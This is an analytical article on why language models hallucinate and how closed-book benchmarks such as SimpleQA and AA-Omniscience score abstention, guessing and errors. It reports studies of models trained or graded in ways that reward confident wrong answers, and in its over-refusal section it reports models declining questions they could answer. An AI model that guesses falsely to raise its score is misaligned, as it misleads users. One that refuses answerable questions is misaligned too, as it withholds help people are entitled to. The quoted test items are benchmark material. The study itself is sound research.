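The exact lower bound on the error rate for N training examples is the share of facts seen once minus δ, 2/|E| and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. For birthdays, 2/|E| is only about half a percentage point. With a million examples, the last term is nearly 12 points, so if 20% of facts are seen once, the bound is only about 8%. With 100 million examples, it is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues add that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship.

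The supplement also describes a calibrated learner that gets close to this bound. It memorises every answer it has seen, and on other questions it guesses or abstains at the rates found in the training text. Its memory is unlimited, so its errors come entirely from missing data.

### How popular benchmarks grade "I don't know"

After pretraining, a developer can train a model to abstain instead of guessing. To explain why models still guess, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know", including the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of maths problems, the programming benchmark SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

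The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user chats on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, the grader gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

The survey shows that abstaining rarely improves a model's score on the tests that developers advertise. It is weaker evidence that these tests cause false answers about birthdays, because most of the ten tests measure reasoning, programming or following instructions. A developer could train a model to attempt every maths problem but still abstain on obscure facts. Developers also don't always seem to follow the incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it abstained far more than o4-mini and had lower accuracy on SimpleQA.

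### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question, which they call an open rubric. The prompt might include the rule that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, or that only correct answers count and the model should make its best guess. Testers then don't have to agree on one correct penalty, since a good model should adapt to any of them.

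Telling GPT-5-mini to guess cut its abstention rate on SimpleQA from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed the same, it got only about 9% of the newly attempted questions right, so most of its earlier abstentions were justified.

The main experiment used the full SimpleQA set and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (*Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the published code, lists GPT-5.2 where the article has GPT-5.) Kalai and colleagues compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers after a simple check meant to reduce errors. The model answered twice and judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. In each cell below, the first score is for ordinary answers and the second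 is with this check.

| Model | No rubric: accuracy | No rubric: net score | Told of no penalty: accuracy | Told of a penalty of 1: net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

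Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the error rate. Without a rubric, the check cut the error rate from 28% to 9% for Gemini, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok and from 30% to 20% for Claude. It also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a rubric, the check improved every score, including those for penalties of 3 and 9.

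Kalai and colleagues changed the method for the case with no penalty. Abstaining would have been pointless there, so the model chose the better of its two answers. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that abstaining improves accuracy. It shows that a developer can use a second answer to raise accuracy when guessing is allowed and to cut errors when it isn't. The check also gave higher net scores without any rubric, as the second column shows, so a hidden penalty would already have encouraged developers to adopt it. Stating the penalty had a separate benefit because the models adjusted to it. Their ordinary answers earned higher net scores, with Grok's rising from 0.02 to 0.22.

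### Can a model avoid false answers by abstaining?

In OpenAI's summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Guo and Li argue that confident errors are the best use of limited memory, even when a model has seen every fact. The two claims are compatible, because a model that declines every question makes no errors, however little memory it has. Guo and Li's argument is about how many correct answers a model must give up to avoid errors.

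Take a model with 5 bits of memory per fact that judges 1,000 claims, 100 of them true. At the log-loss optimum, it gives the same score to all 100 facts and to about 28 of the 900 non-facts. Suppose that accepting a true claim earns 1 point, accepting a false one loses L points, and declining to judge earns 0. Accepting all 128 claims then earns 100 points if L is 0, 72 if L is 1, 16 if L is 3 and about −153 if L is 9. The model should accept all 128 when L is below about 3.6 and decline them all when L is higher. Changing L can't help it reject only the false claims, because it gives all 128 the same score.

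A penalty could do more if it influenced how the model stored facts. By the frontier formula, the same memory could support 60% recall with a false-acceptance rate of about 0.1%. With a penalty of 9, that model would accept 60 true claims and about one false one, for a score of about 52. The penalty adds no memory in either case, but Guo and Li suggest that extra training on random facts can help by leading a model to devote more of its memory to them.

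Kalai and colleagues prove that if no model of a given kind can judge validity well, no calibrated model of that kind can generate text without errors. Limited memory is one reason a model might judge badly. For example, a model with 5 bits of memory per seven-digit card number would misjudge at least about 1.6% of an even mixture of true and false numbers. A calibrated model with the same memory must therefore write false numbers at least about 3% of the time, even if it has seen every true one. This bound is weak, because the rate-distortion formula gives an error rate of about 75% for a model that always answers.

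Limited memory may also explain why models often make up references to publications. Kalai and colleagues observe that this happens even though most publications appear many times in training text, so facts seen only once do not explain it. They attribute the errors to poor models, which would include a model without enough room to store millions of titles.

The OpenAI summary also claims that a small model can recognise its limits more easily. A model with no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas one with some Māori has to estimate its confidence for each question. This is consistent with the memory argument, because declining a whole subject takes almost no memory, while recognising which of ten million strangers' birthdays it has stored takes several bits for each one.

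### Training models to abstain

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two scoring rules. The binary reward gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The ternary reward, which is the net score, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

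Their training method samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the binary reward gives them all −1, so the model gets no signal to prefer abstaining. The ternary reward scores the abstentions higher than the wrong answers. If the group also contains a correct answer, both rewards score that answer highest.

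The table shows closed-book results averaged over four sets of factual questions. R-Tuning, an older method, trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it seems unable to answer, which here means questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
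| with binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| with R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |
| with ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| with binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| with R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| with ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The binary reward nearly eliminated abstention and increased errors, as the expected-value argument predicts. The ternary reward cut Llama's errors by 33 percentage points and its accuracy by only one. If Llama had been equally confident in its right and wrong answers, abstaining would have removed both in equal proportion. It must therefore have had usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong. Wei and colleagues also found signs of this before training, when taking a majority vote over more sampled responses reduced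 the model's errors. For these models and questions, the prediction of an all-or-nothing switch was too pessimistic. Even so, about 40% of the answers the retrained models still gave were wrong.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and from 49.4% to 60.9% on GPQA, while overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The reward was 1 for either a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Under this reward alone, a model would maximize its expected score by answering only when certain. A separate penalty for drifting too far from the original model kept it answering, so how confident it had to be before answering depended on both the reward and the strength of that penalty.

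Rewards can also depend on a model's stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) adds a Brier penalty on that confidence to the reward for a correct answer.

### Over-refusal

A model over-refuses if it declines questions that it could have answered correctly. R-Tuning had this effect on Llama, which abstained on 47% of questions but answered the rest no more accurately than before, so it had given up right answers at about the same rate as wrong ones. With the ternary reward, Llama abstained about as often and answered 11 percentage points more of the questions correctly.

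The ternary reward also eliminated some correct answers. On MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts, Qwen's share of correct answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%, and it abstained on 91% of the questions. Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, which a model with a 50% threshold should give up. Wei and colleagues' averages don't distinguish these from answers the model had good reason to give.

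*KARL* (2026) describes how over-refusal can start early in training. At first, many groups of sampled responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so a fixed ternary reward keeps pushing the model to abstain. The model can fall into an "abstention trap", in which its accuracy stops improving or drops. If every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and give the model no signal to start answering again. The title of *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) refers to this loss of signal. *KARL* tries to avoid the trap by taking account of what the model knows.

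The effect of rewarding abstention also depends on the size of the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### Users and stated thresholds

If users dislike abstention, a company could lose customers to a rival whose model always answers. That would give it a reason to train against abstention even if every benchmark penalised errors. Kalai and colleagues didn't measure what users prefer, so their experiment can't show how strong this pressure is. Some users may also find a guess useful if the model labels it as one. Someone tracing a relative might welcome "possibly 15 June, but check the parish register". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that grading every reply as correct, wrong or an abstention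 leaves out such hedged answers.

A model may also fail to follow the threshold it is given. The four models tested on SimpleQA nearly always abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were correct, although answering was worthwhile only above that level.

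Kalai and colleagues point out that users rarely state a threshold in their questions. A model trained on open rubrics might abstain when the prompt mentions a penalty and guess when it doesn't. A tester can check for this by asking the same questions with and without the rubric.

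## What current closed-book benchmarks show and hide

Developers and analysts use closed-book benchmarks such as SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified, FACTS Parametric and AA-Omniscience to compare what models know. All four consist of short factual questions, most of which can be answered with a name, date, number or place. Their makers choose questions differently, give models different instructions about abstaining and use different headline scores. These choices can change which model ranks first. On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led AA-Omniscience on net score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon led on the measure called the hallucination rate.

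### Where the questions come from

OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024, when leading models already did well on older sets of trivia. It hired people to write questions while browsing the web. A second person answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two answers agreed. Most questions also had to be ones that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, two of OpenAI's models, had answered incorrectly. When a third person answered a sample of 1,000 questions, 5.6% of the answers disagreed with the key. OpenAI traced half of these disagreements to mistakes by the third person or the grader and half to faulty questions, so it estimated that about 3% of the set was faulty.

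Google later selected 1,000 of these questions for SimpleQA Verified. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the test itself, reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Google removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and improved the answer key. The selection also partly favours questions that were difficult for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

FACTS Parametric is the closed-book part of Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). It has 1,052 public and 1,052 private questions on trivia that interests users, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. The answers are in Wikipedia, which developers commonly use as training data, so a model that misses a question has probably seen the answer. That is harder to assume about a fact from an obscure document.

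AA-Omniscience, made by the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, covers professional subjects instead of trivia. A program based on GPT-5 takes facts from technical documentation and other authoritative sources and turns them into questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It then rewrites or drops questions that are ambiguous, too easy or dependent on one particular text. For example, a question asking which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law was too vague, so the program specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

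A model can give the name of that case only if it has stored it. Another question is which type of error JavaScript produces when a program tries to delete a certain kind of property, and a model with general knowledge of the language could narrow the answer to a few candidates. The sets therefore mix random facts with facts that a model can partly infer, and a lucky guess is much more likely on some questions than on others. Unlike a score on Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, a score on any of these sets can't be converted into bits of memory.

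### From answers to scores

SimpleQA has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. AA-Omniscience adds a fourth for answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail. One of its questions asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The answer "28.0" is incorrect, but "25" is partly correct and scores 0, the same as an abstention.

The two benchmarks also treat hedging differently. One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. If a model names the right man but adds that it thinks a teammate scored too, though it isn't sure, SimpleQA grades the answer as incorrect. In an example from the AA-Omniscience grading instructions, a model says it doesn't know who devised a philosophical thought experiment but names two people who might have, one of them correct. This counts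 as not attempted. SimpleQA can therefore penalize a tentative false statement as much as a confident one, while AA-Omniscience can give it no penalty.

The table gives the main score of each benchmark and a dated result. Google DeepMind reported both results from December 2025.

| Benchmark | Questions | Main score | Dated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | Shares correct, incorrect and not attempted | GPT-4o below 40% correct (October 2024) |
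| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | F-score (Google) or share correct (Epoch AI) | Gemini 3 Pro 72.1% correct (December 2025) |
| FACTS Parametric | 2,104 | Share correct | Gemini 3 Pro's error rate 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's (December 2025) |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon 54 (1 November 2026) |

The FACTS Parametric score is based on accuracy, which suggests that its error rate counts every response that isn't correct, including abstentions. If so, the 35% improvement doesn't show whether Gemini 3 Pro gave fewer false answers.

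### Three leaders on the same questions

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the live results page, gives accuracy, the net score (correct minus wrong, here on a scale from −100 to 100) and the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions.

On 1 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. Its share of wrong answers was therefore 68 − 46 = 22%, which leaves 10% for abstentions and partly correct answers. Its hallucination rate is 22/(100 − 68), or about 69%.

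Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If c is its share of correct answers and w its share of wrong ones, then

c − w = 0.54 and w = 0.11 · (1 − c)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives c = 0.65/1.11, or about 59%, and w is then about 5%.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on net score, where third place was 46. Its net score was therefore at most 46, which means it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly. In the table, figures marked ≈, ≤ or ≥ are derived from the published ones, and rows may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

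| Model | Net score | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | ≈ 59% | ≈ 5% | ≈ 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | ≈ 22% | ≈ 10% | ≈ 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | ≤ 46 | ≤ 49% | ≤ 4% | ≥ 49% | 4% |

The published figures are rounded to whole numbers, so Fable's hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 73%. The difference between Fable and Carbon is far too large to come from rounding.

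For every 1,000 questions, Fable gave about 94 more correct answers than Carbon and about 174 more wrong ones. Carbon leads on net score because each wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds. Fable would lead if the penalty were below about 0.54 points. Jackson and colleagues suggest a future version might lower it to 0.5. With the same answers, the two models would then be nearly tied, with Fable at about 57 and Carbon at about 56.

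Small gaps in net score also mean little because a different set of questions would have given slightly different results. With 3,000 questions, the standard error is about 1 point for Carbon and 1.5 for Fable. Carbon's 8-point lead is well outside that range, but the 2-point gap between Fable and second-placed Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 48, is not. Jackson and colleagues ran each model only once because ten repeats of the original test barely changed the scores. Those repeats used the same questions, so they don't measure how much the scores depend on the choice of questions.

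News reports have confused these measures. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, based on its net score. However, Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, compared with 4% for Argon. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that, according to Google, Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal tests. This does not necessarily contradict the benchmark, because an unsupported claim in a task with sources is different from a wrong answer in a closed-book test.

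### The denominator of the hallucination rate

The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. A model that answers 99% of questions correctly and gets the other 1% wrong therefore has a rate of 100%, while one that always abstains has a rate of 0%.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 40. Its rate is 20%, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 50 questions it did not answer correctly. If its developer then teaches it 30 of the facts on which it abstained, it will have 80 correct answers, the same 10 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. Its rate will rise to 50% (10 of 20), although it makes no new errors.

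Models that get the same share of all questions wrong can have very different hallucination rates, because the rate's denominator includes only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, the lowest of any model. (Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another.) It therefore gave wrong answers to 26% of the 84% of questions it didn't get right, or about 22% of all questions. Fable also got about 22% wrong on the newer questions, but its hallucination rate was about 69%. The two sets of questions differ, so this comparison doesn't show which model is more careful.

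A model can also lower its hallucination rate by withholding answers that are probably right. Suppose it is 95% sure of its answers to 60 questions, 60% sure on 20 more and 10% sure on the remaining 20, and these confidence levels are accurate. If it answers the first 80, it gets about 69 right and 11 wrong, for a net score of 58 and a hallucination rate of 35%. If it answers only the first 60, it gets about 57 right and 3 wrong, which lowers its hallucination rate to 7% but also lowers its net score to 54. The prompt makes this choice harder because it describes admitting ignorance as better than a wrong answer but doesn't specify the penalty for a wrong answer.

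Users may care more about what share of the answers they receive is wrong. Excluding partly correct answers, about 7% of Carbon's answers and about 24% of Fable's were wrong. Carbon also does better on this measure, but the difference is much smaller than the one between 11% and 69%.

The choice of denominator also affects the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's general ranking of models. The index includes AA-Omniscience but doesn't use its net score. Instead, accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. A model that always abstained would get 5 of these 15 points. Fable gets about 8.36. If it turned abstentions on 1% of the questions into correct answers, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose 0.11 for its higher hallucination rate. The net loss of 0.01 points is small enough to depend on rounding, but a scoring rule should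 clearly reward a model for replacing "I don't know" with the right answer.

### Retired questions and published questions

When Jackson and colleagues introduced AA-Omniscience, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A program that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. By March 2026, the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis listed for the first version of the benchmark was 56%, for Gemini 3 Pro.

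The benchmark was becoming too easy to show differences between the best models, so in October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced it with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company dropped saturated questions, which most models answer correctly, and the 600 questions it had published. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones.

Most models score lower on v1.1 as a result, although the models have not changed. For example, a model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 200 wrongly and abstains on 200 has a net score of 40. Removing 250 of the questions it answered correctly leaves it with 350 correct answers out of 750, so its accuracy falls from 60% to 47% and its net score from 40 to 20. Its hallucination rate stays at 50% because its calculation excludes correct answers. This is one advantage of the hallucination rate, though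 the new and corrected questions in v1.1 can still change it.

The best net score rose from 4.8 to 54 in a year even though the questions became harder, so comparing scores across the two versions understates progress. Because the questions were chosen for their difficulty, the 54 can't establish that even the best models are far from reliable, though Tom's Hardware takes it as a sign of that. Artificial Analysis could lower the score again by retiring more of the questions that models now answer correctly.

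Artificial Analysis publishes some questions so that developers can test their own models, and keeps the rest private so that nobody can train on them. When v1.1 launched, Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on the two parts. The correlation was 0.991, and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so a developer can use these to estimate a model's overall score. Jackson and colleagues warn that the public part of the first version was too small to give reliable results on a single subject.

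The comparison is weaker evidence that no developer has trained on the public questions. Few could have done so before the launch, and one model with a 10-point advantage on those questions would raise the average of 86 models by only 0.12 points. The comparison will be more useful later, if a new model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones. It can't detect training on the documents behind the questions, because that would help equally with public and private questions, but a model that has learned those documents does know the facts.

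SimpleQA Verified has no such safeguard because OpenAI published the original questions. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct saw them in training.

### Telling a model to guess

On 27 August 2026, Epoch AI began asking models for their best guess on every SimpleQA Verified question, with no penalty for a wrong answer. The added instruction starts "This is a guessing game, not a test". Epoch chose the wording after testing nine instructions, as well as the question alone, on 12 models and all 1,000 questions.

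Before Epoch added an instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. Haiku's accuracy therefore couldn't exceed 18%, however many questions it could have answered correctly. Among the models Epoch retested, the instruction cut the average share of declined questions from 15% to less than 1%, and Epoch then retired the old scores.

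With this instruction, accuracy better measures how much a model can recall, which suits Epoch because it feeds the scores into an index of general capability. But the errors no longer show how the model normally behaves. A model that scores 70% gets nearly 30% wrong because the prompt asked it to guess. Accuracy still doesn't equal the share of facts the model knows, since some guesses will be right by luck.

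AA-Omniscience has the opposite instruction, to admit ignorance, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may behave quite differently there. It answered 55% of the first version correctly, so 45% of its responses were not correct. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than that of the earlier Gemini 3. The earlier rate can't have been above 100%, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's was at most 62%. At least 38% of its responses that were not correct, or 17% of all its responses, were therefore abstentions or partly correct answers. The same model declined only 2% of SimpleQA Verified when given the questions alone. Some of this gap may come from harder questions, but the instruction probably explains part of it.

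Accuracy alone would not have shown this improvement. If The Decoder's comparison is with Gemini 3 Pro, which had an accuracy of 56%, the newer model's accuracy was one percentage point lower, but the share of all questions it answered wrongly fell by roughly 16 percentage points.

Reports that count every reply other than a correct answer as a hallucination ignore abstention. Sims, in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, writes that Gemini 3 "hallucinates 28 percent of the time" without search. The figure appears to be 100% minus its accuracy of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified. This makes little difference for Gemini, because Kalai and colleagues also found it wrong on 28% of the original SimpleQA questions when they gave it no rubric. The same subtraction for Claude Haiku 4.5 would give a hallucination rate of at least 82%, even though it declined to answer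 in nearly all of those cases.

### Choosing questions that models fail

If a developer keeps only the questions that a model gets wrong, the model will look worse than it is. Suppose two models each know 7,000 of 10,000 facts, and 6,000 of those are the same. The second model can then answer 1,000 of the 3,000 questions that the first gets wrong. A benchmark made from those 3,000 questions would give the first model 0% and the second 33%, although they know equally many facts.

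SimpleQA's filter is less extreme because OpenAI required only that most of the questions draw a false answer from either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. It will still have lowered the scores of those two models more than those of unrelated ones. A question on which both models abstained would not have met the requirement, so GPT-4o's results are weak evidence of how often it gave a false answer instead of abstaining on ordinary questions.

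Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on models from many companies, which spreads this effect more evenly. They acknowledge a separate risk that the wording might suit models from the same family as GPT-5, which wrote the questions. Artificial Analysis claimed in its launch announcement that, on difficult questions, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Filtering by difficulty affects this result too, because more models would have scored above zero on a set with more easy questions.

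Researchers can easily forget the limits of a filtered question set when they use it for another purpose. For the New York Times, the AI company Oumi put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Google Search and checked the AI-written summaries. About 91% were correct in February, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. The summaries draw on web pages, so this was an open-book test. Sims suggests that users could see more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour, based on an error rate of about 10% and 5 trillion searches a year. The calculation assumes that every search gets a summary and that everyday searches are as hard as questions chosen because AI models failed them. According to The Decoder, a Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and doesn't reflect what people search for.

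A difficult question set is still better for ranking strong models. If two models both answer every question about capital cities correctly, a tester has to ask about rarer facts to see which one stores more.

### Errors in the grading

A language model grades the answers to AA-Omniscience. For the first version, Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. But the instructions they gave it contain conflicting examples. If the right answer is 100 million, "100.2 million" is correct because it matches to the last significant figure, but if the right answer is 28 million, "28.1 million" is only partly correct because it gives too much detail. In another example, a person's height is 1.73 metres and "1.75" counts as correct. A grader that followed these examples could reasonably give similar answers different grades.

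Grading mistakes affect the net score more than accuracy. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of all answers as incorrect, accuracy falls by 1 point and the net score by 2.

The grader has changed twice since then. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Luna would replace Gemini 3 Flash as the grader for AA-Omniscience and would also replace the graders for two other benchmarks. It said that the new grader agreed strongly with human judgement but gave no error rate. Intelligence Index scores rose by less than a point for most models and by 2.7 points for one. These changes don't isolate the effect on AA-Omniscience, which made up only 12% of the index at the time. For AA-Omniscience alone to raise the index by half a point, its two components would have had to rise by about 4 points on average.

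Faulty questions matter more as models improve. OpenAI estimated that 3% of SimpleQA questions have faults of some kind. If 3% of AA-Omniscience questions had a wrong answer in the key, and Carbon gave the true answer to those it attempted, the grader would mistakenly mark about 1.9% of its responses wrong, or about two-fifths of Carbon's derived share of wrong answers. The actual share may be lower because Artificial Analysis corrected some faulty questions for v1.1. But when a model is marked wrong on only 5% of questions, a tester should check those errors by hand before using them to study hallucination.

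### Scores and model size

Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published weights, larger ones were clearly more accurate. This fits Li's finding that recall of obscure facts rises with the logarithm of the parameter count. But larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis reports that Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than larger models in the Kimi K2 family because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 also had a higher net score than some larger models.

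A model's size may limit how many facts it can store, while its later training may largely determine when it abstains. A small model can get a net score close to zero by declining nearly every question, which would have put it above most models when the benchmark launched. The net score is therefore a poor measure of memory. Accuracy with abstention permitted is only somewhat better, because a cautious model declines questions it could have answered correctly. Instructing models to guess, as Epoch does, would give a fairer comparison between models of different sizes.

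Comparing the leading commercial models this way is harder because their developers rarely publish the models' sizes. When Grok 4 had the highest accuracy at launch, Artificial Analysis suggested that its size might be the reason, citing Elon Musk's statement that it had 3 trillion parameters.

### What a missed question leaves open

The AA-Omniscience grading instructions include an example question about which Arkansas county contained a farm that was the subject of a court case decided in 1963. The correct answer is Faulkner County. An answer of Polk County loses a point, and an answer of "I don't know" scores 0.

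Neither score shows whether a fact was in the training data. Jackson and colleagues estimated when each fact first became public, and fewer than 2% of the questions depended on information from 2025, so it's unlikely that many facts were too recent. But an old court record could still be missing from the training text or appear there only once. A tester who doesn't know whether a fact was included can't tell whether the model forgot it or was never trained on it. FACTS Parametric narrows the possibilities by relying on Wikipedia, though it doesn't show how often each fact appeared in a model's training data.

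A model that answers "I don't know" might also have been able to name the right county. A benchmark that permits abstention without also asking for a guess counts the fact as unrecalled, while one that only asks for guesses can't show whether the model would have abstained. Epoch could have provided some evidence about both recall and abstention by publishing its old and new results side by side for each question.

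An answer such as "Polk County" doesn't show how confident the model was. AA-Omniscience prompts models for the answer alone, which discourages them from expressing doubt, and a single attempt can't show whether the model would name the same county again. Stable total scores over ten repeats don't show this either, because a model could name a different wrong county each time and lose the same number of points.

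A model's share of wrong answers also can't stand in for its false-acceptance rate, because the benchmarks test whether models can supply answers, never whether they reject false claims. Arkansas has 75 counties, so there are 74 false claims about which county the farm was in. A model that answers "Faulkner County" might still agree with a user who insists that it was Polk, and one that abstains might accept a dozen counties if asked about each in turn. The benchmarks also include only questions about things that exist, so they don't show how a model responds to a question about an invented court case.

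## Testing with false claims and invented entities

To measure a false-acceptance rate, a tester must present a model with something false, which SimpleQA and similar benchmarks never do. The tester can use a claim that is certainly false or a question with no true answer, such as one about an invented court case. If the model answers as though the case were real, that counts as a false acceptance.

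A model may accept a false claim because it has not memorized enough to tell the claim from a fact, does not reason through the question, or goes along with what the user seems to believe. The kind of test item largely determines which of these causes the test detects.

| Kind of item | Example | What a model needs in order to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered true claim | "Maria Lind's birthday is 15 March", when it is 14 March | The stored date |
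| Invented person or thing | A request to describe a printer from the made-up brand JetPrintIMIO | A record of the names it knows, exact enough to exclude this one |
| False premise | "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" | The knowledge that she won two, and readiness to correct the user |
| Unanswerable question | How much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with no weight stated | Noticing that the weight is missing |

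Altered claims about random facts test memory most directly, because a model can't work out a birthday by reasoning. Invented names also test memory, but a request to describe an invented printer assumes that the printer exists, so the model also has to contradict the user. Most models have stored that Curie won two Nobel Prizes, so a model that gives a year for her third has probably failed to check the premise. More memory would make no difference in the dog example.

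The categories overlap, since any question about an invented printer has a false premise. False premises also vary widely. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts those in questions about images into three types and thirteen subtypes, according to the ability a model needs to spot them.

### Mixed names and made-up brands

One task in *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of hallucination tests, uses two sets of invented names. For the first, the researchers made 8,000 names, such as *Penapis lusitanica*, for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing or swapping words from real ones. For the second set, they had language models invent 1,950 names for businesses, events and product brands. Because models often recognise names they invented themselves, two models proposed names and a third combined them, and the three took turns in these roles.

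The researchers then asked 13 models about each name, using prompts that assumed the named thing existed. Llama 3.1 70B judged whether each reply treated the thing as real, and agreed with human judges about 95% of the time. The table shows results for nine of the models. Its first column gives the share of questions each model declined to answer in a separate *HalluLens* task, which has 5,000 short questions answerable from Wikipedia.

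| Model | Declined Wikipedia questions | Accepted mixed names | Accepted model-invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 41% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 11% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 67% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 69% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 60% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 66% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 64% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 95% | 78% |

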